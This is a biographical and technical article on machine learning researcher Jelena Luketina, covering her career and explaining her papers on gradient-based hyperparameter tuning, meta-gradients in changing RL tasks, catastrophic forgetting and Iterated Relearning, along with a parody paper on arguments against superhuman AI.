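# Jelena Luketina: career and research in machine learning

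## Career from Aalto University to the UK AI Security Institute

Jelena Luketina is a machine learning researcher whose papers deal mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Luketina worked as a research assistant at Aalto University in Finland, interned at the AI company DeepMind, studied for a doctorate in Shimon Whiteson's group at Oxford, and has reportedly since moved to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government. Luketina's entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists ten works from 2015 to 2024. Nine are research papers, on subjects ranging from the automatic tuning of training settings to the effects of human feedback on language models, and the tenth is an April Fools' joke. There is little public information about Luketina's career, and for some steps the only source is a single footnote.

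### The machine learning behind the papers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Give it an input, say the pixels of a game screen, and it returns an output, say a score for each possible move. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Gradient descent repairs this in small steps. A computer works out how the network's error (the "loss") would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

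$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope with respect to each weight, and $\alpha$ for the step size.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is for problems where nobody has a list of right answers. An agent acts in an environment, such as a maze or a video game, and occasionally receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent picks its next action using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network and can also be trained by gradient descent. The agent also has to explore by trying some unpromising actions, because otherwise it may settle on the first thing that works and never find anything better.

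How much to explore is a hyperparameter, a setting of the training process that ordinary training does not learn. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) gives other typical examples, including the step size $\alpha$, the discount (how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one) and the weight of extra penalty terms in the loss. People usually choose these values by repeating the whole training run with different ones. Luketina's first paper and the 2022 one are both attempts to choose them by gradient descent instead.

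### From physics to Oxford

Most of what is public about Luketina's early years comes from a three-sentence, undated biography on the University of Oxford group's website. Before machine learning, Luketina studied physics and applied mathematics, "dabbling in science communication", according to the biography. It gives no university, degree or year for that period.

Luketina then worked as a research assistant in Aalto's Deep Learning and Bayesian Inference group. (Bayesian inference is the practice of revising probabilities as evidence comes in.) The biography doesn't date this job either, but Luketina's first paper, on tuning hyperparameters by gradient, appeared as a preprint in 2015 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. Its co-authors were Mathias Berglund, Klaus Greff and Tapani Raiko, and Raiko was a researcher at Aalto at the time. The job therefore probably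 covered 2015, but how long it lasted before or after that year is unknown.

Luketina studied for a DPhil, Oxford's PhD, focusing on deep reinforcement learning ("deep" because the agent's policy is a neural network with many layers). The computer science department's entry, University of Oxford's *Jelena Luketina*, lists Kellogg College as the college, Shimon Whiteson as the supervisor and 1 June 2024 as the leaving date, but gives no starting date. A 2018 paper already lists Oxford as Luketina's affiliation, which implies about six years as a doctoral student.

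Luketina's leaving date does not show whether she received a doctorate, since some people leave doctoral programmes without one, and the department's entry lists no degree or thesis title. A thesis deposited in Oxford's archive would settle the question. Until one is found, it is safe to call her a former doctoral student but not to say that she holds a doctorate from Oxford.

### DeepMind, once or twice

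Luketina appears to have worked at DeepMind as an intern. The Oxford biography uses the word "internship", and nothing in the printed record suggests she held a staff position.

The number of internships is less clear. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) described a way for one system to learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Six of the seven authors give DeepMind as their affiliation and Luketina gives Oxford, but neither the affiliation notes nor the acknowledgements mention an internship. The 2022 meta-gradient paper lists five authors at DeepMind and Luketina at Oxford, with a footnote to Luketina's name that reads "Work done during an internship at DeepMind". The footnote gives an Oxford contact address, so this internship almost certainly took place during the doctorate.

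The Oxford biography, however, lists a DeepMind internship under *previous* experience, alongside the Aalto job. Taken at face value, that puts an internship before the doctorate, and *Progress & Compress* would likely have come from it. Luketina could have done the work in London and been at Oxford by the time the paper came out. The two papers also have no DeepMind author in common, as one would expect from separate stays with separate teams.

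Luketina may instead have interned only once, during the doctorate, and updated the biography afterwards, having joined the 2018 project as an outside collaborator. That seems less likely than two internships, because a doctoral student whose co-authors all work at one company has usually spent time there. Luketina is also listed second on the preprint, but dblp lists Luketina third on the conference version, so the order is weak evidence. No source states that there were two internships, or gives a date for either.

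### Whether Luketina worked at Meta

Two late papers raise a similar question about Meta. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) studied how tuning with human preferences affects language models. Four of the seven authors were at Meta and two at University College London. Luketina's affiliation was again Oxford, and the footnote about an internship at Meta refers to Robert Kirk, the first author. Luketina's part was small. In their contribution statement, Kirk and colleagues credit Luketina with having "assisted in the AlpacaFarm evaluations", which test how well models follow instructions.

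Luketina led the other paper, *Compositional Interfaces for Compositional Generalization* (Luketina, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). The team built agents from interchangeable modules so that the agents could handle combinations of inputs, actions and instructions they had not met in training. The work goes back to a 2023 workshop, according to ML Anthology's publication list *Luketina, Jelena*, and the team presented it at a 2024 conference whose proceedings came out in 2025. The proceedings entry lists four names without employers, so a stay at Meta is possible but unconfirmed.

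### The AI Security Institute

Luketina's reported move to AISI is the least well-supported part of the chronology. No known staff page, paper or announcement confirms it, so the starting date and team are also unknown.

AISI has web pages for some of its staff. Marie Buhl's page, for example, gives a name, the title "Research Scientist" and a LinkedIn link. No such page for Luketina has turned up. The list of contributors to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is roughly in order of first name and goes from James Wright to Jessica Wang with no Jelena between them. This is only weak evidence against her move to AISI, because the list covers the people who worked on one report and AISI may not give everyone a web page. The dblp entry doesn't help, because it was last updated in March 2025 and would not include a later paper with an AISI affiliation.

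Luketina does have one connection to AISI through Robert Kirk, a former co-author who led the language model study and now works there. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Kirk as acting lead of AISI's alignment red-teaming sub-team, which stress-tests models for tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control. His presence makes a move by Luketina a bit more plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

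AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is meant to give the government a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has tested leading AI systems since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the department announced its present name on 14 February 2025. AI Now (2025), a policy research institute, saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of a turn towards military and security uses. In an October 2026 post, AISI researchers described removing dangerous material from the training data of openly released protein models, and found that the safeguard worked but might not survive further training. In another post that month, they described testing whether AI coding agents could rebuild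 published biological tools from limited information.

### Recurring co-authors

Six people wrote more than one paper with Luketina, all during the Oxford years. Five of them co-wrote *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019). The sixth, Maximilian Igl, led *Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of how changing data during training harms an agent's later performance. It appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at a conference in 2021.

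| Co-author | Works with Luketina |
|---|---|
| Shimon Whiteson | The language survey (2019); *WordCraft*, a test of common sense in agents (2020); the non-stationarity study (2020); *Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features* (2022) |
| Tim Rocktäschel | The language survey; *WordCraft* |
| Nantas Nardelli | The language survey; *WordCraft* |
| Gregory Farquhar | The language survey; the non-stationarity study |
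| Edward Grefenstette | The language survey; the human feedback study (2023) |
| Maximilian Igl | The non-stationarity study; *Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features* |

Whiteson co-wrote four papers with Luketina, as one would expect of a supervisor. Nobody from the Aalto paper or either DeepMind paper appears a second time, so Luketina's longer collaborations all came from Oxford.

### The supersized machines paper

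*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) is the odd item on the list, and is dated 1 April. Luketina wrote it with Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage, Daniel Filan, Carrick Flynn, Michael Page, Anders Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Max Tegmark. Flynn, Sandberg and Snyder-Beattie were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity, and Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper lists no affiliation for Luketina.

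Garfinkel and eight colleagues give seven deadpan proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. Replacing "large" with "intelligent" turns the proofs into familiar arguments against the possibility of superhuman AI. Garfinkel and colleagues never name their targets, but readers can match most of the proofs to real arguments without much difficulty.

The parody argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight or even "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". There are infinitely many measures, and any machine will beat us on some and lose on others, so talk of supersized machines is not even wrong. This mimics the argument that "smarter than a human" has no definite meaning because intelligence is not one quantity. The premise is reasonable, since a person can be brilliant at chess and hopeless at reading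 faces. The parody challenges the step from this premise to the conclusion. An excavator is taller, heavier and bulkier than its driver, and people can agree that it is bigger without first picking the correct measure of size. A critic can fairly answer that height and weight tend to go together and mental abilities may not, but this turns the objection into a factual claim about which abilities machines will gain, which could be false.

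Another of the seven arguments is that no machine could be larger than that same machine plus a human, so machines can only ever add to human largeness. A footnote recommends research on stilts. The argument parodies the reassurance that people working with AI will always outperform AI alone. If anything, the parody makes that reassurance look stronger than it is. A machine plus a person is always larger than the machine alone, though that has no bearing on whether the machine is larger than the person. But a person and an AI together can perform worse than the AI alone if the weaker partner overrules the stronger one.

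The "hard problem of largeness" is a parody argument that even a physically huge machine would never *truly* be large, because it would lack the deeper, non-physical largeness of somebody who is "living large". The name comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem", the question of why physical processes in a brain come with conscious experience. The parody applies to people who hold that a computer may calculate but can never really think. They may be right about consciousness, but that is not a reason not to worry, because a machine could be dangerous without being conscious, just as a falling crane is dangerous without being large in spirit.

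The last of the seven arguments combines quantum mechanics with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. The physicist Roger Penrose had used both to argue that human thought is not computation. Garfinkel and colleagues write down an integral, mention sets that contain themselves, say that the remaining details are too technical for a general audience, and conclude that supersized machines "cannot be made".

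The joke shows only that an argument is flawed if it would also prove that there are no cranes. It does not show that superhuman AI is possible, close, or dangerous. The only passage that takes a serious position is a footnote to the conclusion, where Garfinkel and colleagues observe that many of the academics who worry about supersized machines already accept that none will arrive soon. Those academics think it is worth preparing for distant or unlikely events. Garfinkel and colleagues ironically call this view controversial and say it is responsible for pandemic preparedness and seatbelts.

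The paper is weak evidence of Luketina's own views. There is no statement of who wrote which part, and the names after Garfinkel's are in alphabetical order, so Luketina's fifth place has no meaning. It is fair to infer that in 2017 Luketina thought these particular dismissals of superhuman AI were bad and was in touch with people who studied the risks professionally, but inferring a forecast or a level of concern would be a stretch. No other public statement by Luketina about AI risk has surfaced.

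## Adjusting training settings by gradient

Testing every combination of four hyperparameters, with five candidate values each, takes 5⁴ = 625 complete training runs, and each additional hyperparameter multiplies the total by five. In *Scalable Gradient-Based Tuning of Continuous Regularization Hyperparameters*, Luketina, Berglund and Raiko (2015) proposed adjusting hyperparameters while the network trains, so that most of the search happens in a single run. Klaus Greff joined as an author for the 2016 conference version, and the acknowledgements include Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

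### One update, step by step

The Aalto team tuned regularisation, which is meant to stop a network from simply memorising its training examples. One form is an L2 penalty, which adds to the loss an amount that grows with the square of each weight. Another is random noise added to the input or inner layers. The network memorises if regularisation is too weak and hardly learns if it is too strong.

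The method's name, T1–T2, refers to two sets of data. T1 is the ordinary training set and T2 is a smaller validation set, which the weights never train on directly. Each cycle starts with a normal weight update on T1:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_1 \frac{\partial F_1(w_t, \lambda_t)}{\partial w}, \qquad F_1 = C_1 + P$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $\lambda_t$ for the hyperparameter, $C_1$ for the error on T1, $P$ for the penalty (whose strength is $\lambda$) and $\eta_1$ for the step size. Next, $\lambda$ takes a step that lowers $C_2$, the error on T2 with no penalty added. Since $C_2$ does not contain $\lambda$, the hyperparameter affects it only through the weights, and the chain rule has to go through the weight update that has just happened:

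$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \eta_2 \frac{d C_2(w_{t+1})}{d \lambda_t} = \lambda_t + \eta_1 \eta_2 \, \nabla_w C_2(w_{t+1}) \cdot \frac{\partial^2 F_1}{\partial \lambda \, \partial w}$$

The new symbol $\eta_2$ is the hyperparameter's own step size. The last factor is the amount by which a slightly larger $\lambda$ would change the slope that the weights follow. (The preprint folds $\eta_1$ into $\eta_2$, and prints a plus sign in the weight update where descent needs a minus.)

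Suppose a network has one weight, $w = 2$. Its training error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$, its validation error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and its penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, with $\lambda = 0.1$, $\eta_1 = 0.1$ and $\eta_2 = 0.5$.

1. The slope of the penalised training loss is $(2-3) + 0.1 \times 2 = -0.8$, so the weight moves to $2 + 0.08 = 2.08$.
2. The slope of the validation error there is $2.08 - 1 = 1.08$. A smaller weight would have been better.
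3. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 F_1 / \partial\lambda\,\partial w$ is just $w$, which was 2.
4. The hyperparameter becomes $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1.08 \times 2 = 0.208$.

The penalty has doubled because fitting the training data was moving the weight past the value that suits the validation data. If the cycle continues, $\lambda$ settles at 2, where the penalised training loss is lowest at $w = 1$.

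The update requires only the product of the mixed derivative with one vector, so a computer doesn't have to calculate the full derivative, which could be slow with millions of weights. It can estimate the product from two ordinary gradients at slightly different weights. This takes at most two extra forward and backward passes through the network, so the added computation is comparable to that of an ordinary weight update.

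### What the Aalto experiments found

Luketina and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object). On MNIST they used networks of up to eight layers, with 55,000 training and 5,000 validation images. They tuned noise levels and L2 penalties, using either one value for all layers or one per layer, and tuned at most about 20 values at once.

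The settings started at random values, some of them wrong by orders of magnitude, and moved into the region that a grid search had identified as good. An early version of the preprint gives an average MNIST test error of 1.04%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had reached 1.25% in earlier work, and four other published methods ranged from 0.79% to 1.03%. So T1–T2 was competitive with hand-tuned methods but not better than the best of them. The conference version shows test error only in scatter plots, so its SVHN and CIFAR-10 results are hard to compare with those of other papers.

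T1–T2 changes a network's penalty during training, so the network's performance might depend on the whole sequence of penalties, in which case the final values alone would be of little use. To check, Luketina and colleagues retrained networks from scratch with the final values held fixed. The retrained networks usually did slightly better than the originals. T1–T2 can therefore be used to search for penalty values before one ordinary training run. This search takes little compute, though the team acknowledged that an exhaustive search would probably still find better values.

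### The cost of looking one step ahead

A penalty acts on the weights throughout training, but T1–T2 accounts for only its effect on the latest update. Luketina and colleagues called the method "greedy" for this reason and said they could not guarantee that it converges.

Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, worked out what the approximation leaves out. Let $w^*(\lambda)$ be the weights after training has finished under penalty $\lambda$. The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, gives their exact response to a change in $\lambda$:

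$$\frac{d w^*}{d \lambda} = -H^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 F_1}{\partial w \, \partial \lambda}, \qquad H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Inverting $H$ exactly is impractical for a large network, so Lorraine and colleagues summed the first few terms of the series on the right, which converges when the loss is suitably scaled. T1–T2 uses only the first term, so it treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. The Aalto team had already noted this link to the exact formula.

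In the one-weight example, the true curvature is $1 + \lambda$, so when $\lambda$ reaches 2 the approximation overstates the weight's response threefold. This error is harmless here because it changes only the length of the step. With many weights, the error can also change the step's direction, because weights in flat directions respond to a penalty far more than weights in steep ones.

The one-step shortcut, which uses the identity matrix, still works surprisingly well. Lorraine and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 together with a second network that altered the training images, and treated that network's 6,659 weights as hyperparameters. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the identity matrix and 94.6% with three terms of the series, so the shortcut captured three quarters of the gain. Their experiments also showed that hyperparameters can overfit the validation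 set, a problem the Aalto team had worried about but barely seen with 20 hyperparameters. When Lorraine and colleagues tuned a separate penalty for each of a network's 50 million weights, the network reached 100% accuracy on 50 validation images but did much worse on new ones.

Short lookahead is much more damaging for learning rates. Wu, Ren and colleagues explain why in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), using a loss shaped like a long, narrow valley. Noisy updates bounce the weights between the walls, while real progress comes from moving along the gently sloping floor. Smaller steps reduce the bouncing and lower the loss immediately, so tuning with short lookahead keeps shrinking the steps until movement along the floor almost stops. Even with 100 steps of lookahead, the tuned learning rates were too small by multiple orders of magnitude. This confirmed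 the Aalto team's suspicion that local information would not be enough to tune learning rates, which was why they had left them alone.

### Tuning an agent whose task keeps changing

In RL, the best setting may change during training. An agent that has mastered a task should explore little, but if the rewards then change, it should explore a lot. Even the best constant value is a compromise between the two.

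Meta-gradient methods adjust training settings, or hyperparameters, while the agent learns. In the 2022 study, Luketina and colleagues used the same two levels as T1–T2. The agent makes $K$ ordinary updates to its weights, and an outer loss evaluates the resulting policy on the agent's experience. The gradient of that loss, backpropagated through the $K$ updates, adjusts the hyperparameter. The team tried $K$ = 1, 3 and 6.

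A plain meta-gradient retains nothing from earlier task changes, so after each one it has to raise the setting again gradually. The team therefore replaced the number $\eta$ with a small neural network, $\eta = g_\omega(c)$, whose input $c$ is a set of "context features", such as the agent's last ten average rewards. The meta-gradient trains the network's weights $\omega$. Once $g_\omega$ has learned to raise exploration when rewards fall, it can do so immediately at the next change. A "rich" context also included the agent's predictions of future reward and the errors in them.

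The experiments used small grid worlds. In Two Colors, the agent picks up one of two objects on a 5×5 grid for a reward of +1 or −1, and the objects swap values every 100,000 steps. In Switching MDPs, the environment changes the walls and rewards at the same interval by drawing a new grid from a set of 4 or 1,000. For the actor–critic agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, the tuned setting was the weight of a bonus for keeping its actions random. For the Q(λ) agent, which learns the value of each action, it was $\epsilon$, the probability of a purely random move.

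The table shows average total reward over ten runs, in the paper's units. All the tuned agents in the table used a variant called bootstrapped meta-gradients, which favors settings that bring the current policy closer to the one the agent reaches after several more updates.

| Agent and environment | Best constant | Tuned, no context | Tuned, reward context | Tuned, rich context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
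| Actor–critic, Two Colors | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| Q(λ), Two Colors | 0.58 | 1.78 | 1.93 | – |
| Q(λ), 4 grids | 14.77 | 14.79 | 15.00 | 16.03 |
| Q(λ), 1,000 grids | 12.03 | 11.71 | 13.36 | 13.63 |

Context accounted for most of the gain in three of the four rows. The exception is Q(λ) on Two Colors, where tuning without context already tripled the reward. The actor–critic's exploration bonus jumped after each change of task with context but stayed almost flat without it. The gains with four grids are smaller than the standard deviation between runs (1.4 to 2.2), so they are weak evidence of improvement.

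The name "meta-gradient" applies only loosely to the Q(λ) rows, because the team set $K$ to zero for those agents, so no gradient passed through the learning updates. The tuner compared the agent's current highest-valued action with its highest-valued action after further training, and raised $\epsilon$ where the two differed.

To see what $g_\omega$ had learned, the team fed it five made-up reward histories. Rising, flat and falling histories with the same average produced different outputs, so the network responded to the trend in rewards as well as their level. In Two Colors, its output encouraged the most exploration when rewards were low or falling.

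The comparison with constant settings slightly favors meta-gradients, because the actor–critic baseline used the best of five constants, while each tuned version used the best of 24 combinations of its own settings. Those settings include a learning rate for the tuner, so someone still has to choose hyperparameters for the tuning itself. The evidence for context is stronger, because the versions with and without it had equally large searches. The study did not test meta-gradients against a hand-written rule that raises exploration whenever reward drops, which would have been harder to beat.

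Luketina and colleagues had expected tuning to help more as tasks changed faster. In Two Colors this held only up to a point, and when the objects swapped every 25,000 steps, no meta-gradient method beat the constant baseline. Adding statistics about the agent's position lowered performance, probably through overfitting. The team noted that rewards stayed within a fixed range, which makes it easier for $g_\omega$ to generalise, and left environments with less repetitive patterns to future work.

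### Longer lookahead and machine-made learning rules

The simple form is still in use. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with agents that learn from recorded data, trains a coefficient by differentiating through one update, much as T1–T2 did.

Others have extended the lookahead to all of training. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute exact gradients through thousands of steps for models with billions of weights. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so their algorithm saves a few and reruns stretches of training to recover the rest. For 1,000 steps, it can save roughly 30 states, but this requires training about four times over. On CIFAR-10, they found a learning-rate schedule as good as one from grid search. Exact gradients through standard training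 routines were often infinite or useless, so the team had to redesign the routines to make small changes in a setting have smooth effects.

In RL, researchers have gone from tuning a few numbers to learning the entire update rule. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, in which a neural network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and outputs the loss the agent trains on. The network starts out random, hundreds of agents learn from it in parallel, and a meta-gradient from their performance improves it. Satinder Singh, a co-author of Luketina's 2022 paper, and Gregory Farquhar, a co-author from Oxford, both worked on DiscoRL. It matched or beat the best hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, including games not used in its discovery. One version, Disco103, came from 103 environments, and *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering it took 60 hours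 on 2,048 of Google's AI processor cores.

Disco103 has done less well in tests in small environments. Gaspard compared it with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on six games, and Disco103 did better on two. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read game variables or console memory, whereas Oh and colleagues had used large networks that read images, so the result is better evidence of how far the rule transfers than of its peak performance.

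Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, looked at adaptation to change, the subject of the 2022 study. When Luo reversed the controls in a simple catching game, Disco103 recovered slightly less well than DQN if both agents stored the same amount of past experience. The gap widened when Luo emptied the storage at the moment of the switch. Disco103 had at first seemed to recover far better than DQN, but in that comparison the agents stored different amounts of experience.

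Evolutionary search and language models offer alternatives to meta-gradients. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), a comparison that Shimon Whiteson co-supervised, Goldie, Wang and colleagues note that cutting the gradient off after a fixed number of steps biases it, and cite evidence that evolutionary search often finds better rules. They found that language models could write effective RL algorithms after few trials if they had a good one to start from. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) also uses language models to write RL algorithms, as does *RLDISCOVER* (2026), in which the model edits the code of working RL programs. These searches avoid both the bias and the infinite gradients, but they require training an agent to score each candidate, and Luketina and colleagues set out to avoid such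 repeated training in 2015. *RLDISCOVER* reduces this training by testing candidates in stages, which takes about a fifteenth of the estimated computation needed to evaluate them all in full.

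## Learning when data and tasks change

A meta-gradient can raise an agent's exploration when its task changes, but the network's weights still depend on everything it trained on before. New training may erase a skill the agent will need again, a problem Luketina worked on with a DeepMind team in 2018. Earlier training may also make the network worse at learning something new, which she worked on with colleagues at Oxford in 2020.

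### Keeping old skills

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network loses an earlier skill while training on a new task. Gradient descent lowers the error on the current data only, so it can overwrite weights needed for earlier tasks. Schwarz and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten characters of 50 alphabets, one alphabet after another. At the end, its average accuracy across all 50 was 26%, compared with 88% for separate networks trained on one alphabet each.

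Their method, Progress & Compress (P&C), needs no stored data from old tasks and doesn't grow as tasks accumulate. It has two networks, a "knowledge base" that holds the earlier skills and an "active column" that learns the new one. In the progress phase, the knowledge base stays frozen while the active column trains without any restriction. Extra connections let the active column draw on the knowledge base at every layer:

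$$h_i = \sigma\left(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i + \alpha_i \odot U_i\,\sigma(V_i h^{\text{KB}}_{i-1} + c_i)\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of the active column's layer $i$, $h^{\text{KB}}_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer below in the knowledge base, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Training adjusts everything else, including $\alpha_i$, which scales the old features' contribution.

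In the compress phase the roles reverse. The active column stays fixed, and the knowledge base learns to reproduce its outputs, which is distillation. For task $k$, the knowledge base minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_k(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{KB}}(\cdot|x)\right)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \gamma F^*_{k-1,j}\left(\theta_j - \theta_{k-1,j}\right)^2$$

The first term measures how far the knowledge base's output probabilities $\pi^{\text{KB}}$ are from the active column's, $\pi_k$, averaged over inputs $x$. It is zero when they match. In the second term, $\theta_j$ is a weight of the knowledge base and $\theta_{k-1,j}$ is its value after the previous task. The importance score $F^*_{k-1,j}$ (the Fisher information) estimates how much the outputs for earlier tasks would change if that weight moved. The same change is penalized a hundred times as much for a weight with a score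 of 100 as for one with a score of 1, so the new skill ends up mostly in weights that mattered little for the old tasks.

The penalty is a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) that uses less memory. EWC stores a set of weights and scores for every past task, while the "online" version keeps one set and updates the scores by $F^*_k = \gamma F^*_{k-1} + F_k$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, old tasks gradually count for less. At 0.99, the value P&C used for the alphabets, the first alphabet's contribution to the scores falls to about 61% of its original size after 49 more alphabets. The team also rescaled the scores for each task, because otherwise a nearly deterministic policy gets more protection than a more random one.

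The table shows average accuracy over all 50 alphabets. "Finetuning" is ordinary training with no protection against forgetting. Learning without Forgetting tries to keep the network's old outputs on the new data from changing. Progressive networks add a new network for each task and freeze the earlier ones.

| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |
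| Learning without Forgetting | 62.1% | 66.5% | 0.2 million |
| EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 0.4 million |
| P&C | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.7 million |
| Progressive networks | 86.5% | – | 108 million |
| Separate networks | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

After one pass, P&C's lead over online EWC is far smaller than the variation between task orders, which is about three points. The second network was only worth adding when the alphabets repeated, which is a somewhat easier problem than learning each task once and retaining it.

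Atari games gave stronger evidence for using two networks. The team measured an agent's score on a new game as a percentage of the score it would reach by training on that game alone. After five earlier games, P&C reached 128%, finetuning 98% and online EWC 57%. So a penalty that protects old skills can badly impair new learning if it applies to the network doing the learning. When the agents later cycled through six games, P&C did much better than the alternatives on several and about as well or slightly worse on the others. On eight similar 3D mazes, where old skills carry over easily, P&C learned a new maze about as well as finetuning.

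The 128% result came from runs in which the active column started each game with new random weights. When the column kept its weights, the benefit fell from 131% after one earlier game to 101% after five. Schwarz and colleagues suspected that the column was making little use of the knowledge base. In hindsight, the drop also looks like loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn.

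P&C needs to know when the task has changed, though not which task it is facing. The team left gradual drift to future work.

### Temporary changes with lasting effects

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) found in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bad early training data can do lasting harm, even though networks forget so easily. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes through the data and altered the data only during the first 1,000. One classifier started with a small fraction of the images and gradually received the rest. Another started with wrong labels, which the team corrected a few at a time. A third was trained like the second, except that the remaining wrong labels changed on every pass.

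All the classifiers then trained for 1,500 passes over the full, correct data. Their final training errors were almost identical, between 0.17% and 0.20%. On new images, the error was 14.8% for the classifier that had correct data throughout, 16.8% for the one first trained on changing wrong labels, 19.2% for the one first trained on fixed wrong labels, and 23.4% for the one first trained on the growing dataset.

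The team's explanation, the "legacy feature" hypothesis, is that a network keeps using its existing features if they are good enough, even when better ones are available. To test this, they varied how much of the early data was unaltered, then measured how useful the early features were by training only a new final layer on top of them. Early features that supported about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while those that supported about 60% markedly lowered final performance. This is evidence against another explanation, that bad data makes parts of the network stop working, because then the least useful early training should have done the most damage.

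An RL agent's training data change even if its environment never does, for three reasons:

1. A beginner sees only situations near the start of a maze or game, and a better agent gets further.
2. The agent estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and the correct answer changes as its policy improves.
3. The agent trains these estimates partly on its own later estimates, so the targets move even while the policy stays the same.

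### Replacing the network

A classifier can simply start again on the corrected data. An agent can't, because the data it needs come from playing well, and a fresh agent plays badly. Igl and colleagues' solution, Iterated Relearning (ITER), discards the network but keeps its behaviour. After a period of normal RL, a "student" network with random weights learns to imitate the current agent, the "teacher". The student then replaces the teacher, normal training continues, and the cycle repeats. The student's loss is

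$$L_{\text{student}} = a\,L_{\text{actions}} + b\,L_{\text{estimates}} + L_{\text{RL}}$$

The first two terms penalise differences from the teacher's action probabilities and reward estimates, and $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary RL loss. The weights $a$ and $b$ shrink to zero during each distillation phase, so the student gradually shifts from copying the teacher to pursuing reward. In the main experiments, the student learned alongside the teacher from the same data, so the agent didn't have to play extra games, although the teacher was still changing a little.

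The team also tried the idea on the damaged classifiers. Students that saw only a teacher's answers for the training images reached the accuracy of a classifier trained on correct data throughout. The teachers got about 99.8% of the training labels right, so the students were in effect training from scratch on correct labels. The result still shows that the damage was in the teachers' features, not in their answers on the training set.

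In RL, the team added ITER to PPO, a standard algorithm. It raised rewards in Multiroom, where an agent crosses up to four rooms to reach a goal, and helped most in layouts with more rooms. It also sped up learning in Boxoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The most direct test of generalisation was ProcGen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, where agents trained on 500 levels and then played new ones. Averaged over six games, ITER improved test scores for both PPO and a stronger method designed for generalisation. In *Climber* it improved scores on new levels but not on training levels, as the hypothesis predicts. In *BigFish* it improved both, so it may simply have helped the agent learn that game.

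Igl and colleagues picked the six games because the baseline showed a large performance gap between training and test levels and kept improving on the test levels. This selection was reasonable because each run took four graphics processors about a day, but the average gain probably overstates how much ITER would help across all of ProcGen. ITER also requires training a second network and choosing how long distillation lasts. Performance drops when the new network takes over if distillation is too short, and learning slows if it is too long. In Boxoban, a length that worked early on became too short once the agent had learned a more complex policy.

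### Choosing features for later tasks

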